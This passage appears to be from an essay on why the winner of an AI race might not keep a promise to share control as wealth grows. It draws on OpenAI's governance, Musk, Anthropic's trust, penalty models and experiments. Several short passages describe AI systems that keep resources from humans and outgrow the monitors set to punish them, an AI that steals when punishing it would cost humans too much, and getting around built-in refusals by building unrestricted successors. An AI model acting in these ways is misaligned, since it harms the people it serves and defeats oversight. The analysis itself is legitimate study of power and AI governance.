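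In December 2024 OpenAI planned to free its for-profit company from the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal power over the change. The nonprofit therefore still appoints the company's directors, though nearly all the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect. The two states preserved a check on the company but did not give the public a vote.

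### Founders who wanted control

OpenAI's founders had argued about control when it was still small. In September 2017 they were discussing creating a for-profit company, and Elon Musk, who had provided much of the early funding, wanted to run it. In emails made public through his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He said the board would grow to about 12 people, or perhaps 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world.

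Musk was promising to share control after getting it, and his co-founders did not believe him. A week later Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, warned in an email that the plan could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that he didn't want this. Sutskever worried that Musk would change his mind once the company made real progress, and that he and Brockman could not stop him by threatening to leave, because by then the company would matter more than any individual. In the same email, Sutskever questioned why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive.

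Musk ended the negotiations and left OpenAI's board in 2018. Sutskever had described the time inconsistency problem almost exactly, except that he could refuse. Nobody can know whether Musk would have kept his word. All of the founders also feared that a rival, Google DeepMind, might build AGI first, so they could have wanted control for that reason and not because they enjoyed it.

By 2025 Musk was the richest person in the world and was negotiating with the shareholders of Tesla, his car and robotics company. On a call with investors that October, he said he was not comfortable building a "robot army" if shareholders could later remove him, and that he wanted strong influence over it. In November, with more than three-quarters of the votes cast in favor, shareholders approved an award of shares that could raise his stake to about a quarter of the company and be worth about $1 trillion if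 Tesla met very ambitious targets.

Musk clearly still wanted control after making hundreds of billions of dollars. How much he would pay for it is harder to tell, because the shares in his award carried both money and votes. Offering him the votes without the money would be a better test. In 2024 he said he wanted about 25 per cent of the votes, which would give him influence but still let others overrule him. If he meant this, he wanted protection against removal rather than the power to decide everything alone.

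The founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have gone further than most in giving up money. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of them had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. A founder with $10 billion who kept the pledge would still have $2 billion, enough for any ordinary private purpose.

The pledge does not transfer any decisions about AI. A founder who gives away the proceeds of selling shares can still run the company and choose which causes receive the money. Anthropic deals with control separately, through a structure it announced in 2023, under which a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust would gain the right to choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they can put its public mission ahead of profit.

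This limits the founders and ordinary shareholders, who could otherwise choose the whole board. But it gives control to a few trustees rather than to the many parties who would take part in a shared deliberation. It also depends on courts that can enforce company law against Anthropic.

### Sharing without being made to

None of these people had a decisive strategic advantage. The British elite feared its workers, Musk needed the votes of Tesla's shareholders, and OpenAI needed investors and the consent of two states. Their behaviour therefore reflects both what they wanted and what others allowed, which biases the evidence in both directions. A ruler who represses people because he fears a coup might repress them less if he were safe, while an elite that shared the vote because it feared a revolution might have kept the vote to itself if it had felt safe.

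The emir of Qatar comes closer to having a free choice at home, where he has no serious opposition, though he still wants his people's loyalty and depends on foreign customers for his gas. His generosity suggests that a secure and very rich ruler may pay for other people's comfort, at least if there are few of them and he considers them his own. There is no similar example of a secure ruler who became rich and then gave the public a binding say that he could not take back. Norway doesn't qualify, because its voters already had such a say before the country found oil.

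## How abundance changes penalties and fears

Growth affects the penalty for breaking a promise as well as the temptation to break it. It may also affect how dangerous the winner thinks it is to share any control.

### Fines and strikes that growth makes trivial

Suppose a winner with logarithmic utility would gain 0.05 points of utility by taking back control, however rich it is, and that breaking its promise brings a fine *F*. The fine costs it

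−ln(1 − *F*/*W*).

A $1 trillion fine takes 0.105 points from a winner with $10 trillion, which is enough to make the winner keep its promise. If the winner has $10 quadrillion, the same fine takes only 0.0001 points, so the winner breaks the promise and pays. The fine stops deterring the winner once its wealth passes about $20 trillion, little more than one doubling from $10 trillion. To deter a winner with $10 quadrillion, the fine would have to be about $490 trillion.

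The cost of a minimum income follows the same formula, with the total bill in place of the fine, so growth that makes a fixed gift painless makes a fixed fine painless too. The fine can still enforce a promise of money, because a winner that owes $1 trillion and faces a $2 trillion fine for not paying does worse by cheating, however rich it is. But the fine fails to enforce a promise to share control, because the gain from keeping control does not shrink as wealth grows.

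A strike also works like a fixed fine. Suppose people's work produces $60 trillion a year in an economy of $120 trillion. A general strike would then cut output by half. If AI raises output to $6 quadrillion and people produce as much as before, the same strike would cut output by only 1 per cent, a loss of about 0.01 points. The winner could then do without the workers, and if it had loyal AI systems, it wouldn't need their consent either.

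A commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, an online post about AI and political power, imagines a company that invents one of two enormously powerful kinds of nanobot. One kind runs itself, and the other works better the more people manage it. A company with the first kind has a reason to take over, while a company with the second has a reason to recruit many people and share the proceeds with them. The example suggests that a winner's wealth matters less than whether other people can withhold something it needs.

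### Penalties that keep pace

If the penalty takes a share *s* of the winner's wealth, it lowers the winner's utility by −ln(1 − *s*), however rich the winner becomes. Taking 5 per cent is just enough to outweigh a gain of 0.05. If the winner expects to escape the penalty half the time, it has to be about 10 per cent. Even a penalty that was sure to be imposed would have to take more than half of the winner's wealth to outweigh the temptation of 0.69 in the earlier example of the United States and China.

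*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* derives a similar rule for a population of AI systems that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Systems that leave a share to humans can avoid being outcompeted by greedier ones only if the expected sanction for greed is at least as large as that share. In the model, if the monitors come from the same population, enforcement weakens as the greedy systems spread.

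Even a penalty that takes a share of the winner's wealth can fail to deter them if their wants are nearly satisfied. In the earlier table on the price of control, someone with utility −1/*W* and 100 units of wealth would give up 92 per cent of it to keep control, so only a larger penalty would deter them.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. An unconvinced rival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining that advantage. This promise is much narrower than a promise to share decisions, since the United States would only have to respect other countries' sovereignty. But a financial penalty that looks very large today might seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and more powerful. Patell and Guest call this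 the power shift problem.

A damaged reputation may not matter much to such a country either. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it, and a dominant state may no longer need other states' cooperation. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, because Americans might prefer leading an admired country to ruling as tyrants, but probably not enough to make the promise credible.

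In their basic model, a state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. An aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from domination. Spending money in advance does not prove good intentions, because an aggressive state will spend it just as readily to avoid a war now and have the chance to dominate later. For the same reason, a company's generosity during the AI race is weak evidence of what it will do after winning.

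Patell and Guest discuss putting valuable assets in escrow, which means handing them to a third party that keeps or destroys them if the owner breaks its promise. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI doesn't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A country could also house many of its AI chips abroad. It could keep using them remotely, so it would not need them back, and the host could seize or destroy them if the country broke its promise.

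If a tenth of the winner's computing power always stayed abroad, the penalty would grow as the winner grew. But the winner would have to keep sending chips as it built more, which is another promise it could break. It might also take the chips back by force. The host could make this harder by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack on anyone else. The winner would then have to overpower the host and its other victim at the same time.

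A penalty could also be automatic. For example, a country's military data centres could lose power if sensors detected that it had launched a first strike. Under a similar rule in the Iran nuclear agreement, UN sanctions returned after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A richer winner would lose more from such a penalty, so it would worry more about a false alarm or a rival faking the signal.

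### Making the promise impossible to break

Patell and Guest use the term foreclosure guarantee for an action that makes a promise very difficult or impossible to break later. For example, developers might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, or that refuse to help attack other countries even when their operator orders it. Engineers might design weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. A winner might protect shared deliberation by building AI systems that refuse to carry out major decisions without an assembly's approval.

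If a guarantee of this kind worked, the winner's wealth would no longer matter, because the winner could not buy its way out. But developers do not yet know how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Other countries would also need to know that the winner had no secret data centres running systems without the restriction. Even a system that refused to attack anyone might do ordinary research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse. If developers solved these problems by making the restriction permanent, any mistake in it might be impossible to correct.

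Wealth matters again if the winner can build a second set of machines without the restriction. If this costs $5 trillion, a winner with $10 trillion would have to spend half its wealth, but one with $10 quadrillion would spend 0.05 per cent. A restriction that the winner can avoid by building new machines is therefore like a fixed fine, which deters a richer winner less. Patell and Guest suggest a speculative remedy, in which any attempt to build unrestricted systems could trigger damage to the existing ones.

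They conclude that a commitment may be feasible if rivals are unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage or would want to exploit it. Even modest reassurance might then prevent a war. A commitment is much harder if rivals are certain of both. Once one side has gained the advantage, its rivals can be unsure only about its intentions.

### Binding promises in the laboratory

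In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014) used an experiment with 160 students in Argentina to test how much binding promises matter. Half the students played a ruler and half a citizen, although the instructions called them player 1 and player 2. The citizen decided how hard to work, and the ruler could tax everything the citizen produced. A pair could earn a total of 2.5 points if the citizen worked as hard as possible, but only 1 point if the citizen did not work. Each point was worth about $5.

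The ruler could promise a limit on the tax, or give up the power to tax in return for a payment the citizen had promised. Galiani and colleagues varied the probability that the computer would enforce each promise. The prediction in the table assumes that both players are selfish and don't mind lying.

| Whose promise was binding | Predicted total | Actual total | Rulers who gave up power |
|---|---|---|---|
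| Nobody's | 1.00 | 1.51 | 10% |
| Ruler's, with 25% probability | 1.88 | 1.53 | 4% |
| Ruler's, with 75% probability | 2.50 | 1.96 | 3% |
| Citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 51% |

In the group where no promise was binding, people cooperated more than the theory predicted, but not because rulers were generous. Rulers in that group who kept their power took about 96 per cent of what the citizens produced. In all four groups, rulers who were free to change the tax set it higher, on average, than they had promised.

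A 25 per cent chance of enforcement barely raised the total, while a 75 per cent chance raised it by nearly 30 per cent. Galiani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Juergen Bracht and Nick Feltovich with a similar result. One player could put money in escrow and would lose it if they kept all the proceeds of a joint investment. Only a large deposit worked as a commitment. So a penalty that growth has made too small may be little better than no penalty.

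When the citizen's promise was binding, about half the rulers gave up power, and they received 1.19 points on average. The rulers who refused had been offered only 0.74 and earned 1.02 by staying in charge. Many of them may have refused because the offer was too low, rather than because they wanted power for its own sake.

People may therefore give up power if they can be sure of a good enough payment. But the rulers in this experiment had no fortune to protect, and the citizen could produce something they wanted. A winner that is already rich would care more about a guarantee that others would not take its fortune or imprison it.

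### Fear of what others will do

Once a winner shares control, others may remove it, punish it for what it did during the race, or overrule it on something it thinks vital. It avoids these dangers if it keeps all the power, so fear makes the promise harder to keep.

Property owners had similar fears about democracy in the nineteenth century. In 1842 the historian Thomas Macaulay predicted that universal suffrage would end property and civilisation, and Karl Marx also thought that capitalism and democracy could not last together. Przeworski (2004) points out in *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy* that they were wrong. Workers' parties governed several capitalist countries for long periods without confiscating property.

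Przeworski's data on 199 countries suggest that wealth makes such conflicts less severe. Between 1950 and 1999, a democracy with an income per person below $1,000 (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for prices) could expect to last about 11 years, and one with an income between $3,001 and $6,055 about 61 years. No democracy richer than that collapsed, although about 70 poorer ones did. *Democracy as an equilibrium* (Przeworski, 2005) explains this with a model in which parties decide after each election whether to accept the result or fight for a dictatorship. In a rich country they would lose too much by fighting, so voters can redistribute more income without provoking a coup.

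However, these figures cover countries that already shared power. Przeworski found that dictatorships did not become more likely to turn democratic as they grew richer, and Singapore was still a dictatorship at an income of $18,300 per person.

His explanation of why workers left property alone also fits an AI winner badly. Workers held back because they worried that the owners would support a coup, and because future wages depended on the owners' willingness to invest. A winner that had given up control for good could not threaten a coup, and AI could run its factories equally well for new owners. That winner would have better reason than Macaulay had to fear for its property.

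Whether wealth reduces this fear depends partly on what a winner would keep after being removed. The table shows how much utility a winner with 100 or 10,000 units of wealth would lose if it kept either a fixed pension or a share. As before, only figures for the same utility function are comparable.

| What the winner keeps | ln *W*, at 100 | ln *W*, at 10,000 | −1/*W*, at 100 | −1/*W*, at 10,000 |
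|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pension of 1 unit | 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 per cent of its wealth | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Growth removes the fear only in the bottom right-hand case, where the winner's wants are nearly satisfied and it can count on keeping a share. A constitution that guaranteed former rulers a small share of their wealth could therefore make such a winner much more willing to take the risk, though it would have less effect on a winner that expected prison.

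Expecting growth can make fear worse. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell studies states and factions that fight because they expect to become weaker. Suppose fighting now is worth 60 units to the weakening side, and waiting a year to fight is worth 45. The other side would like to make up the 15-unit difference, but nobody would believe its promises about later years, so it can offer at most this year's output. If that output is 10 units, the weakening side fights now.

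If everything is ten times larger, the difference is 150 and this year's output is 100, so the weakening side still fights. At the original scale, where the difference is 15, an unusually good year with an output of 20 would have kept the peace. But if output will rise tenfold only from next year, the difference is already 150 while there are only 10 units to offer. A winner that has to share control just before an economic boom is in a similar position, because nothing others own today could compensate it for losing its say over a much richer future.

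Some fears have little to do with money. Some people expect fewer coups once everyone is comfortable, but one commenter in the discussion of *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* replies that factions will still fear for their existence. The commenter argues that AI would let a ruling group ignore popular revolts and make it easier for groups to combine against a rival, and that without scarcity people might fight more over identity. They withheld examples as too political for the forum, so this is more conjecture than finding. Still, a religious minority that expects a hostile assembly to ban its way of life would not feel safer just because everyone had become richer.

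The comfort that keeps people from attempting a coup may also make them less willing to resist one, or to punish a winner that breaks its promise. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that can either buy what it wants from humans or steal it. The threat of punishment is credible only if punishing the AI would hurt humans less than the theft would. Suppose a human winner pays everyone $40,000 a year and then cancels a vote on distant galaxies that most people value at $1,000. Those people are unlikely to risk their income to get the vote back.

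People who lose a vote in a democracy can hope to win a later one, which Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* describes as one of their main reasons for accepting defeat. The same hope could lead a winner to accept losing many ordinary votes, but not an irreversible one, such as a vote to launch self-replicating spacecraft. A poor civilisation lacks the resources to launch them, so growth will bring more of the votes that a winner would most fear losing.
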